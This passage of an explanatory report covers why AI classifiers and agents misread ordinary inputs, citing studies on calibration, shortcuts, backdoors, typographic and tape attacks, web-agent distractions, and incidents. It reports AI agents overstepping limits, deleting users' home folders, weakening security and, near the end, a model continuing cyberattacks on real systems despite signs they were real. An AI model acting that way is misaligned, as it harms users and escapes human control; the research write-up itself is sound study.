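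These results measure failed tasks, and not all of the failures are misperceptions. A car's software produces a list of objects that an engineer can check for errors, but many robot policies go straight from image to movement. If a robot arm misses a can, the policy may have misjudged where the can was, or located it correctly but moved badly.

Newer policies do much better on the same test. In October 2026, *ΔWAM* reported a policy that completed 98.2% of the unchanged tasks and 87.8% of the changed ones, so the changes still raised its failure rate nearly sevenfold, from 1.8% to 12.2%. It completed 96.2% of tasks when the arm started from a new position, which had been one of the worst conditions a year earlier. It still has difficulty with changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of the objects.

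*Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compared a new method, JAM, with a baseline on 1,506 of the changed tasks. When the camera had moved and the underlying model was Ovis-U1, JAM completed 71 tasks that the baseline failed, and the baseline completed 9 that JAM failed, a gap far too wide to be chance. With another model, Wan, the counts were 31 and 28, a difference that could easily be chance. JAM therefore made one model much less sensitive to a moved camera but had little effect on the other, so a maker that adopts it would still have to repeat the test on its own robot.

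## Why does a model report high confidence in something it has misread?

Many misreadings come with a high confidence score, such as the 90% that the Kenwood students allege for the bag of Doritos. In other cases the score drops, which gives some warning, as when flashing emergency lights hid a parked car from a detector. One reason for the high scores is the arithmetic that turns a model's output into a percentage, and another is what the model learned from its training pictures.

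### How raw scores become percentages

A classifier first computes a raw score for each label, which can be any number. Most classifiers then apply a function called softmax, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

p_k = e^(s_k) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_K))

Here s_k is the raw score for label k, and K is the number of labels. Suppose a car's camera films a billboard with a picture of a stop sign, and the classifier has three labels:

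| Label | Raw score | e to that power | Confidence | Confidence if raw scores double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 6 | 403.4 | 97.6% | 99.96% |
| Advertisement | 2 | 7.4 | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| Other | 1 | 2.7 | 0.7% | under 0.01% |

Doubling the scores raises the confidence to over 99.9% without adding any evidence that the sign is real. The confidence depends only on the gaps between the scores, so scores of −4, −8 and −9 would also give 97.6%. A high percentage can therefore mean that one label fits badly and the others fit even worse.

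A classifier's percentages must add up to 100, so one with no label for the moon has to divide them all among the labels it has. An "other" label helps only if the model has learned to give it a high score for unfamiliar things. Some detectors avoid this constraint by scoring each label separately, but they can still give a picture of a stop sign a high score for "stop sign".

### Confidence far from the training data

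Confidence can even grow as an input becomes less like anything in the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for a common type of network. Its units, called ReLUs, pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. As long as the same units output zero, each raw score changes in a straight line as the input changes.
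2. The network has a finite number of units, so if all the numbers in an input keep growing in proportion, the set of units that output zero eventually stops changing.
3. From then on, the raw scores move along straight lines with different slopes, and the gap between the highest score and the rest keeps widening.
4. Softmax turns the widening gap into a confidence that approaches 100%, as it did when the scores doubled.

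Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues therefore also measured confidence on real pictures. One network had learned to sort small photographs into ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Its average confidence in its top label was 94.9% on new photographs of those kinds, 80.0% on pictures of house numbers, 73.8% on classrooms and 82.5% on blurred noise. The last three sets matched none of the ten labels, and dividing confidence evenly would have given each label 10%.

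They then retrained the network on noise images as well, penalising any confident label for them. Its average confidence on house numbers fell from 80.0% to 26.3%, and its error rate on ordinary photographs did not rise. But its confidence on classrooms hardly changed, at 74.5%. They found confidence harder to reduce when unfamiliar pictures were structured like the training pictures. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) offers a guarantee for inputs far from the training data by adding an extra label that comes to take most of the probability. A stop sign on a billboard is a harder case because it looks very much like the training pictures.

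### Calibration and why it fails in use

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are correct. Developers can improve calibration after training by dividing the raw scores by a constant called the temperature. They choose the temperature so that confidence matches accuracy on a set of test pictures. In the billboard example, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence from 97.6% to 82.1%. The top label is still "stop sign", because dividing by a constant does not change the order of the scores.

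Calibration can fail under distribution shift. Suppose that, of every 100 test pictures in which a detector reports a stop sign with 98% confidence, 98 show a real sign and two show a printed one. The detector is well calibrated on those pictures. An advertiser then puts up a billboard that shows a stop sign, along a road that has one real stop sign. A commuter drives past both every day, and the detector reports a stop sign each time with 98% confidence but is right only half the time. The score depends on the image, which doesn't show how common such billboards have become.

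Vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about pictures, can be much worse calibrated than this. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,000 questions about photographs. Its average confidence was 99.9%, but only 55.6% of its answers were right. The researchers suggest that the way they computed confidence from short answers may be partly responsible. Even so, the scores were useless for deciding which answers to trust, because every answer scored at least 90%. Lowering every score to 55.6% would have made average confidence match accuracy, but it still wouldn't have helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

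Asking a model to state its confidence in words or numbers does not solve the problem. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains a model to give separate confidence scores for what it sees and how it reasons. In the paper's manual review of 1,000 answers, most of the confident wrong ones came from visual hallucination, where the model described something absent or misread what was there. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of the text a model writes before its confidence scores. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the vision score hardly changed in 64% to 73% of cases before the calibration training and in 70% to 79% after it, so the training did not tie the score more closely to the model's own description of the picture.

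### Shortcuts and unaltered photographs

Training rewards any feature that helps a model choose the right label, even one that doesn't define the object. Violet ink on moles was probably such a feature for the skin-cancer software. In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues describe models that associate green pasture with cows, snow with shovels and feeders with hummingbirds.

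A shortcut can also explain high confidence. Suppose a hummingbird and its feeder each add 3 to the raw score for "hummingbird", while two other labels score 1 and 0. With both in the picture, the model's confidence in "hummingbird" is 99%. If the bird flies away, the feeder alone still gives 84%. A test set in which nearly every feeder has a bird would not expose the error.

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 categories, to expose such errors. They downloaded photographs from the web and discarded any that either of two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, labelled correctly. They then chose clear pictures from the rest, each showing only one category. A newly trained ResNet-50 labelled 2.17% of these correctly, while people labelled about 90% correctly. Ordinary classifiers get about 90% right on the usual pictures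 of the same categories.

The researchers selected photographs that ResNet-50 had failed on, so the 2.17% is not an estimate of how often it fails on everyday photographs. Their count for dragonflies gives a better idea. Of 81,413 photographs, 8,925 (11%) passed the first filter, though some of those may have had a wrong label or an unclear subject.

The same photographs also misled classifiers that were not used to select them. DeiT-base, which has a quite different design, got 28.2% right. This may be because the classifiers learned similar shortcuts from the same training pictures. If so, two of them could make the same error with high confidence.

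Training ResNet-50 on roughly ten times as many pictures raised its score only to 11.41%. These networks are now old, so their scores are better evidence of how the errors arise than of how current models perform. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that larger training sets helped much more with artistic versions of objects than with noise, blur and weather. The researchers suggest that large collections already contain many drawings and other artistic versions but few pictures degraded in those ways.

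### Everyday objects as accidental backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model give a particular label whenever a certain pattern or object appears. An attacker can create one by adding mislabelled pictures to the training data. For example, if every training picture of a table with a pencil on it is labelled "chair", the model may learn to give that label to any table with a pencil on it.

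Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, searched two public picture collections for everyday objects that could serve as backdoor triggers. They counted which objects occurred together to identify ones that often appeared alongside many others, such as jeans, which were found with skateboards, guitars and motorcycles. They then changed the labels of pictures containing the chosen object and trained models on the result, which produced working backdoors. Ordinary collections therefore contain enough suitable pictures for an attacker, but the study does not show that a model trained on the correct labels would acquire a backdoor by accident.

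*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, by Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), provides more direct evidence. They found 315 backdoors in 56 normally trained models downloaded from the internet. Scanners designed for deliberately planted backdoors found at most 65. However, the researchers based their search on 20 known types of attack, so many of the triggers may be patterns that a camera would never capture by chance. Accidental backdoors are well documented, but it is less clear how often an object like a pencil sets one off.

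### Text that overrides the object

Written words can especially mislead models trained on captioned pictures. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, labels a picture by comparing it with the text of each possible label and choosing the closest match. According to *SIGNPOST-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Goh and colleagues showed in 2021 that a category name placed on a picture can override CLIP's recognition of the object. Captions often repeat words visible in the picture, so reading those words was probably a useful shortcut in training.

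Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SCAM* by taking 1,162 photographs of objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". For comparison, they covered the writing with the note's colour. The models had to choose between the object and the word.

| Model | Correct with writing covered | Correct with writing visible |
|---|---|---|
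| CLIP, one of OpenAI's larger versions | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

CLIP scored 33.9% where guessing would give 50%, so it chose the written word about twice as often as the object. Across 99 models of CLIP's general type, accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points. Both LLaVA models process images with the same version of CLIP, but the 34B model has a larger language model, which apparently compensated for much of the weakness. The Llama model is larger still and did worse, so size alone doesn't explain the results. The test may overstate the problem, because the misleading word was always one of the two answer choices.

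*Not What You Asked For* (2026) extends this work to a household robot that uses CLIP, with stickers on the objects. An accidental version could be a biscuit tin that now holds sewing thread.

Text is often good evidence, so a model cannot ignore it. Li and colleagues asked 20 models to work out where 5,111 photographs were taken. They used an image editor to remove or replace the text on signs. Removing the text made every model less accurate. Replacing it with the name of a distant place raised the median error from 282 km on the original photographs to 1,347 km. Depending on the model, between 6.5% and 20.1% of the guesses were within 50 km of the false place.

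Even unrelated text that pointed to no particular place increased the error by an average of 959 km compared with the same scene without text. The edits were artificial, but similar conflicts occur naturally. Li and colleagues give the example of Holland, Michigan, where signs may suggest the Netherlands although the surroundings look North American.

Telling the models to look out for conflicts did not reliably help. Gemini 2.5 Flash noticed the conflict in 14.2% of the altered photographs without these instructions and 49.0% with them, but GPT-4o mini's rate fell from 32.8% to 19.3%. Neither model improved at both noticing conflicts and locating the photographs. Better models were not necessarily more robust either. The largest Qwen3-VL model located the original photographs more accurately than a smaller version but did worse when the text was false. The tests included GPT-5.4 and Gemini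 3.1 Pro, and stronger models have come out since.

### Do natural errors and attacks share a cause?

An attacker often starts with a picture that a model labels correctly and computes a tiny change to the pixels that makes the model mislabel it. If the weakness behind such adversarial examples also causes accidental errors, a defence against attacks should reduce those errors too.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that the two are closely connected. They add random noise to a picture and count how often the model gets the noisy copies wrong. If the boundary between right and wrong answers were flat, the distance from the clean picture to the nearest error would be:

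d = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, μ is the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is about 0.23 away. But a small colour picture contains 3,072 numbers, so a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5, away, which is more than 20 times as far as the nearest error.

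Random noise spreads over thousands of directions, so very little of it points towards the boundary, while an attacker can put the whole change in that one direction. The boundaries of real networks are not flat, but Ford and colleagues found distances close to those the formula predicts. On this view, adversarial examples follow from the errors a model makes in noise and need no separate explanation.

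Ford and colleagues also found an error that no attacker had caused. A network labelled a noisy picture "space shuttle" with 99% confidence. After ordinary JPEG compression, which changed the picture in ways people can hardly see, the network labelled it "submarine" with 52% confidence.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, compared ordinary and adversarial errors on an artificial picture-sorting task in which they knew the true boundary between the categories. Ordinary errors tended to be near that boundary, on pictures that people also found harder, while adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When the researchers allowed only changes that produced another realistic picture for the task, adversarial errors fell by 90%. Training on random noise had a similar effect, which fits the argument of Ford and colleagues.

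The two results are compatible because Ford and colleagues studied errors on noisy pictures, while the ordinary errors in the later work occurred on clean ones. There is good evidence that sensor noise and tiny attacks cause errors through the same weakness. The evidence is much weaker that this weakness also explains errors on a billboard that shows a stop sign, which is a sharp, realistic picture in a misleading place.

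*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) shows that misleading associations in the training data can make a model harder to attack, as long as those associations still hold in use. A model can therefore resist attacks because of a shortcut that will cause accidents where the association no longer holds.

### Which errors deserve more attention?

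*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) questions the focus on tiny changes to images. It points out that an attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Wind can also knock over a sign, and a pedestrian may be wearing a shirt with a road sign on it. A car has to handle these cases whether or not anyone attacks it. An attacker can also submit ordinary pictures until the model gets one wrong, so a defence that increases errors on ordinary pictures makes this attack easier.

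Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with part of its argument. He argues that, for security, the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against many models. How much to prioritize resisting attacks depends on how often attackers are present. In one comparison, a model trained to resist attacks was the better choice only if at least 7.1% of its inputs came from the attackers it was designed for. That share could be realistic for a spam filter but seems far too high for road signs.

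In a well-known attack reported by the security firm McAfee in February 2020, its researchers stuck a visible strip of black tape across the middle of the "3" on a 35 mph sign. Beene (2020), in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*, reports that a Tesla then read the limit as 85 mph. According to CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*, the car's cruise control accelerated in response. The tests used 2016 cars with Mobileye camera technology, which Tesla stopped using that year, so they are not evidence about newer Teslas.

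The tape supports Gilmer and colleagues' point that an attacker doesn't need to hide the change from people. A streak of mud in the same place could produce nearly the same image by accident. Comparing the reading with a mapped speed limit could catch both errors, whether or not they share a cause inside the model.

### Does training against attacks reduce natural errors?

In adversarial training, developers repeatedly search for small changes to inputs that mislead the model, then train it to give the right label anyway. This reduces some natural errors and increases others. Ford and colleagues found that it helped with noise and especially with blur. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports that it helped models trained on recordings aimed at particular birds to identify birds in general background recordings.

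Adversarial training did not help with the photographs in ImageNet-A, where Hendrycks and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 1.68%, compared with 2.17% for the ordinary one. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the method often lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures and makes error rates more uneven between categories. Moayeri and colleagues found that some forms of it also increase a model's reliance on shortcuts. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) confirms that there is often a trade-off but identifies conditions in which training on altered pictures also helps with natural shifts.

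Fog is a particular concern for cars. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training made a network worse at recognising pictures with simulated fog or low contrast. At the most severe loss of contrast, its accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network. A plausible reason is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small differences between pixels, and in fog a distant car differs only slightly from its surroundings.

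## How do ordinary web pages and files mislead AI systems that read and act on them?

A language model receives the words of a web page exactly as the author wrote them, so when it misreads a page, it has usually misjudged what kind of text it is reading or how that text relates to the question. It may take a joke for advice, much as the camera in Ningbo took an advertisement for a pedestrian. If the model can also click, type or run commands, the same sort of error can lead it to buy the wrong item or delete a folder by mistake.

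### Jokes that became search answers

In May 2024 Google began showing everyone in the United States AI Overviews, which are summaries written by a language model that appear with the ordinary search results. Within about two weeks, people were posting absurd examples. One overview suggested mixing an eighth of a cup of "non-toxic glue" into pizza sauce to keep the cheese on. Pixel Envy's *Google's A.I. Answers Said to Put Glue in Pizza* traces this suggestion to a joke a Reddit user had posted 11 years earlier. Another overview drew on a satirical article to answer "How many rocks should I eat?"

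Google's blog post about the errors, *AI Overviews*, explains that the model combines its training with relevant pages that Google's ranking system finds, and bases its summary on those pages. This works badly in a "data void", where hardly any serious pages address the question. Practically nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat, and few websites discussed it. One that did belonged to a geological software company, which had republished a satirical article on the subject.

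The jokes caused no harm until someone asked a question that few other pages answered. In the terms of ISO 21448, the joke and the question together were the triggering condition. Google had tested the feature on samples of typical queries before launch, but those samples would seldom include a question that almost nobody asks.

Google made more than a dozen changes. It limited satire and user-written content, improved its detection of nonsensical questions, and stopped showing overviews for some queries. It also pointed out that many circulating screenshots were fake, including some about smoking while pregnant, so a screenshot alone is weak evidence of an error. Google reported content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview. That figure covers harmful or obscene content, not wrong answers in general, which don't necessarily break the policy.

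The glue advice soon reappeared from a different source. 9to5Google reports that a developer, Colin McMillen, searched for how much glue to add to pizza and got an overview based on news articles about the original mistake. The articles had repeated the advice to ridicule it, but the overview evidently left out the ridicule.

A joke can also lose its label when other sites copy it. In 2020 the Welsh journalist Ben Black published an April Fools' story on a community news site, claiming that Guinness World Records had recognised the town of Cwmbran for having the most roundabouts per square kilometre. Black marked it as a prank that afternoon, but a larger news website picked it up and left it online. The BBC's *'Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news'* reports that Black searched for the story on 1 April 2025 and found an AI Overview presenting the claim as real. A website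 for learner drivers had also repeated the claim. A model that finds the same claim on several sites may treat them as independent confirmation, although they all come from the same joke.

Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* found overviews repeating a false claim that a video showed asylum seekers arriving in Dover. The video appears to show a beach in Goa, India. Whoever first wrote the caption may have meant to deceive people, but probably not Google's software, so the caption would still be a benign artefact by the test applied earlier to advertisers.

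### What irrelevant text does to an answer

Text unrelated to the question can also lower a model's accuracy. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested models on 11 sets of tasks, including science questions, mathematics and customer service. They added a random document, a random conversation from real chat logs, or a passage another model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The table gives average scores out of 100, weighted towards the lowest scores.

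| Added text | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 72.4 | 72.0 |
| Random document | 70.8 | 54.1 | 61.1 |
| Random conversation | 62.5 | 59.4 | 54.9 |
| Look-alike passage | 48.0 | 47.6 | 50.2 |

The look-alike passages lowered performance the most, but they were made to mislead. The random documents and conversations are closer to what a deployed system encounters by accident. Their effect depended heavily on the task. With a random conversation in its context, Gemini's success rate on retail customer service fell from 74.8% to 40.0%, while its score on competition mathematics fell only from 87.7% to 83.3%. A customer service task is itself a conversation, so the model may have had more trouble telling the two apart.

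Lee and colleagues also gave models tools such as a search function. The tools raised scores on clean input but lowered them on noisy input. The researchers suggest that a model with tools tends to rely on whatever they return, and that a conclusion drawn from irrelevant text in one step becomes part of the input to the next.

Simple remedies did not help a small model called Qwen3-4B, which scored 34.8 with a stray conversation added. Extra instructions in the prompt lowered the score to 32.6, and training the model on examples with noise lowered it to 21.7. The best method, which rewarded the model for identifying the helpful information as well as for answering correctly, raised the score to 40.8. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may cope better.

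In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied the internals of five small open models to find out how the interference works. In their running example, the model completes "The capital of Germany is". They added a sentence before the prompt and measured the change in the raw score for "Berlin", which softmax converts into a probability.

| Sentence in front | Change in raw score for "Berlin" |
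|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| A longer sentence about computers | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

A drop of 1.1 in the score for "Berlin" cuts its odds against any other word to a third, if the other word's score stays the same. The longer sentence about computers did nearly as much harm as a false statement about Germany.

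The models retained what they had stored about Germany. The researchers traced part of the damage to certain attention heads, small components that control how much each earlier word contributes to the next one. When the irrelevant sentence was present, these heads shifted some of their attention from the question to that sentence, then gave more support to words such as "computers" and less to "Berlin". Blocking about ten heads per model, or 1% of the total, from reading the added text recovered 57% of the accuracy lost on four other tasks and kept most of the benefit of helpful text. This is promising, but the largest of the five models has only about 8 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the method works in the far larger models behind commercial products.

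*MUDDLE* (2026) cites earlier research in which some off-topic documents improved answers. Instructions also matter. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a model told to answer only from the passages it receives. Given three true but off-topic passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. With no passages, which meant dropping that instruction too, it got 83.7% right.

A model told to answer only from retrieved passages can decline when they don't contain an answer, which is much safer than recommending glue on pizza. But the model also isn't allowed to use what it learned in training to reject a bad passage. Google built AI Overviews to show only information that top web results support. This protects against invented facts, but AI Overviews can still repeat a joke if it is the top result.

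### The first test of distracting screens

A web agent has a harder job than a system that summarizes search results, because most of what is on a screen is unrelated to the user's task. *Caution for the Environment* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to describe this problem in a case where the user and the agent are both benign and the page is distracting but not malicious.

They built 1,198 test cases, each with a goal, a screenshot and a list of the possible actions. Following the goal counted as correct, following the distraction as distracted, and anything else as invalid. GPT-4 wrote the goals and the distractions, and the researchers inserted them into realistic pages of four kinds:

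- 662 shop homepages with a pop-up box, such as an offer or a questionnaire
- 250 pages of real Google results with one fake result among them
- 176 product pages with one invented product among the recommendations
- 110 chat windows in which other people's messages suggested a different action

Ten models each predicted a single next action, and the pop-ups caused the most trouble overall. The table gives percentages for six of the models. The last column shows how often each model followed the pop-up when it also received a written list of everything it could click.

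| Model | Correct | Distracted | Invalid | Distracted, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.6 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 26.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.3 | 11.9 | 10.8 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4v | 67.4 | 6.6 | 26.0 | 16.3 |
| CogAgent | 52.7 | 30.6 | 16.7 | 53.3 |
| SeeClick | 6.6 | 2.2 | 91.2 | 12.4 |
| GLM-4v | 4.5 | 59.1 | 36.4 | 57.5 |

SeeClick had the lowest distraction rate only because it rarely made a valid click. It often clicked the very top right corner of the screen, where a close button usually is, even though the button was elsewhere. This looks like a shortcut learned in training. With the list, it chose correctly 78.3% of the time.

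With the list, GPT-4o's distraction rate rose from 6.5% to 26.0%. The list should have helped GPT-4o and the other models too if they had followed the pop-ups because they couldn't find the close button. Many of these errors were therefore bad decisions rather than misperceptions. GPT-4o did misperceive the page when it had to list the clickable items itself before choosing. Its invalid actions rose to 45.6%, largely because it tried to click things that were visible behind the pop-up but couldn't be clicked until it closed.

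Real search results were much less of a problem, and the fake result misled GPT-4o in only 2.4% of cases. GPT-4o followed the messages in the chat windows in 19.1% of cases, and GPT-4v followed them in 34.5%.

Some of the distractions fit the description "not malicious" only loosely. The researchers had asked GPT-4 for temptations that hide their real purpose, and one of their examples, a fake alert telling the user to open their email and report what they see, is closer to a scam than to an advertisement. Ordinary pop-ups might therefore distract agents less often than these did, though commercial ones are also written to tempt.

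#### The attempted remedy

Ma and colleagues tried to teach a model to put the user's goal first. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 3,200 examples, each with three unrelated instructions, one of them marked with a special tag. They rewarded the model for following the tagged instruction and ignoring the others. When the trained model was used, the tag marked the user's goal.

The model learned the tag well, picking the right instruction 96.5% of the time on similar examples. Its distraction rate fell from 61.8% to 53.6% in the chat windows but hardly changed with pop-ups (54.3% to 55.7%). The researchers attribute the difference to the goal not mentioning that a box must be closed. A chat message adds a competing instruction, and the tag marks which one to follow. With a pop-up, the model must infer that an unrelated step comes first.

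#### From a promotional box to a wrong click

One test case shows how an agent can go wrong when a user wants it to add an Apple iPhone 11 to the shopping cart.

1. The agent takes a screenshot. A box covers most of the shop's homepage, offering the new Samsung Galaxy S21 at a discount. It contains a cross, a field for an email address and an "Add to Cart" button.
2. The agent looks for things to click. It finds the three in the box and a few menu headings behind it, which won't respond while the box is open.
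3. It compares these with the goal. "Add to Cart" shares most of its words with the user's request, while the cross shares none.
4. It clicks "Add to Cart", and the shop adds a Samsung phone.
5. The next screenshot shows one item in the cart. If the agent checks only that the cart is no longer empty, it will report success.

The agent may have read every word correctly. In the third step, it wrongly connected the button with the iPhone, although the text above the button shows that it belongs to the Samsung offer. The agent should have clicked the cross, even though this would not bring it closer to the iPhone until the next step.

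### Pop-ups, phone calls and slow pages

Tests that use a single screenshot can't measure whether an agent recovers from a wrong click, so later tests let agents continue after a mistake. In *D-GARA*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) interrupted agents on Android phones with permission requests, battery warnings and update prompts, and found that performance dropped substantially. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) adds that translated pages, changed layouts and slow networks, though harmless, can also make an agent fail.

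Even people may disagree about how an agent should respond to an everyday anomaly. *GUI-Robust* (2025) specifies a correct response to each of seven. At a login page, the agent should hand control to the user. When a cookie banner blocks the page, it should report the banner and then accept the cookies, which a user who always refuses cookies would call an error.

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest and most recent of these tests, ran seven agents on 207 tasks, with and without everyday disturbances of 42 kinds. Six of the agents used GPT-5.5 and one used Claude Opus 4.8. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed at least once in three attempts of up to ten steps each.

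| Agent | Undisturbed | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Operating Computer (web) | 85.6 | 71.4 |
| WebVoyager (web) | 31.3 | 17.9 |
| Mobile-Agent-E (phone) | 40.0 | 25.7 |
| AppAgent (phone) | 40.0 | 8.6 |

All the agents in the table used the same underlying model, so the differences between them come mainly from the software around it. The two phone agents did equally well on undisturbed tasks, but one handled disturbances much better. There were only 35 phone tasks, however, so AppAgent's fall was from 14 completed tasks to 3.

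Blurred or washed-out screens hardly lowered completion, though similar changes would interfere with a car's camera. Of the four groups of disturbances, changes in appearance made the agents lose 16.0% of their successes, misleading or contradictory content 26.7%, and delays and interruptions 35.3%. When a call or notification came in, the phone agents failed every task they had otherwise completed, though the test had only about five tasks for each type of interruption. Interruptions are harmful because the screen changes between the screenshot and the click, so even an agent that read the screenshot correctly may click on something that is no longer there.

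The disturbances also led agents to take actions that the researchers had marked beforehand as unsafe for the task. Claude's agent avoided such actions in 98.6% of undisturbed runs and 78.6% of disturbed ones. For AppAgent, the share fell from 100% to 54.3%. An unsafe click may harm the user more than the time lost to a missed task, and a count of completed tasks would not reveal such clicks. Part of the decline came from disturbances that were deceptive designs rather than accidents, such as fake search bars.

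### Harmless requests that end in harm

The user's own words can also mislead an agent. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies unsafe actions that depart from what the user wanted even though neither the request nor the computer contains anything malicious. It excludes plain slips, such as clicking Delete instead of Save. In one example, an agent asked to create an account with limited rights turned on password login for every account, which made the whole computer easier to break into.

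The search for such cases began with 66 ordinary computer tasks. For each task, a language model suggested plausible harms and reworded the request slightly to make them more likely, while keeping the request realistic and harmless. This produced 361 pairs of a possible harm and a reworded request. An agent then carried out each request, and if nothing went wrong, a model tried another wording, up to ten times.

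| Agent | Harm found, system tasks | Harm found, tasks across several applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| Operator | 81.6% | 67.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0% | 86.7% |

These percentages come from a procedure that kept rewording tasks until it found a failure, so they are not the chance that an ordinary request ends in harm. For Haiku and Operator, the researchers kept only tasks that had caused no harm in five runs with the original wording. An automatic judge decided what counted as harm, and people confirmed 79.5% of the cases they checked. For Haiku, about one starting point in ten led to harm that the judge rated high or critical.

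The researchers gave 117 of the confirmed wordings to seven other agents, or versions of agents, and between 35.0% and 53.8% also caused harm there in at least one of three runs, so the problem was not limited to one agent. Many of the requests left a limit unstated. For instance, agents deleted too much when asked vaguely to clean up. A person would usually assume that the request does not include files somebody still needs.

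### Coding agents that deleted files

A coding agent writes and runs commands on the user's computer, and a command with one wrong folder name can delete years of work. In July 2026, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI confirmed that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files belonging to some users of Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI had investigated a handful of reports, according to the statement quoted by Willison (2026). Most often, the model had tried to make HOME, the setting that holds the location of the user's personal folder, point to a temporary folder. It then deleted the personal folder by mistake.

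Sottiaux did not explain the slip in detail, but it plausibly happened because many systems start each command an agent runs with fresh settings. If the agent changes HOME in one command and deletes "the folder at HOME" in the next, HOME already refers to the real folder again. The command would be correct if the change had persisted, as the model assumes. Most of these cases occurred when users had given Codex full access and turned off its sandbox, which restricts what commands can reach.

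In an earlier case, from July 2025, an AI agent misread the result of a command. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, had asked Google's Gemini CLI to reorganise a folder. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* records that the agent's command to create a new folder failed, but the agent went on as if the folder existed. Adversa AI, a security company, explains that Windows renames a file when told to move it to a place that doesn't exist. The first file therefore took the missing folder's name, the second took the same name and replaced the first, and so on until only one was left. The account comes from Gupta, who published what he said was the full log of the session. Listing the folder's contents after the first move would have exposed the error while nearly all the files were intact.

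*Data as Code* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a bug report from a Windows user who had asked Codex to review logs of its past sessions. Codex wrote a command that ran a log as a program instead of opening it for reading. The log began with the model's own instructions, which included a command that deletes the user's personal folder, given as an example of what it must never use. The computer ran that command. OpenAI had not resolved the report when Vaughan wrote about it in August 2026, so this case is less certain than the one Sottiaux confirmed.

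### When a model believes it is in a simulation

A borderline case comes from Anthropic, which in September 2026 published an assessment of four cybersecurity exercises that had gone wrong. Its Claude models read in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The false statement was ordinary text that nobody had written to deceive them.

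Claude Mythos 5 met many signs that its surroundings were real. When Anthropic later showed each piece of output from the session on its own to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of the output to come from real systems. During the exercise, the model had clearly recognised such a sign in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The reviewers at Lawton Chiles Middle School may have made a similar mistake when a boy's military costume made his clarinet look more like a rifle.

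The false statement only partly explains the model's behaviour, so it is not a clear example of a benign artefact. Anthropic replayed parts of the session with stronger signs that the surroundings were real. At one point, this raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that they might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it continued just as often. Only an explicit statement that a system was on the public internet reliably stopped it from continuing by the same route. A model that goes ahead after noticing that the danger may be real has made a bad decision, whatever it misread earlier. Anthropic first attributed the events largely to a mistaken belief, but now describes them as misaligned behaviour involving biased reasoning and recklessness.

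### Why defences against prompt injection may miss these cases

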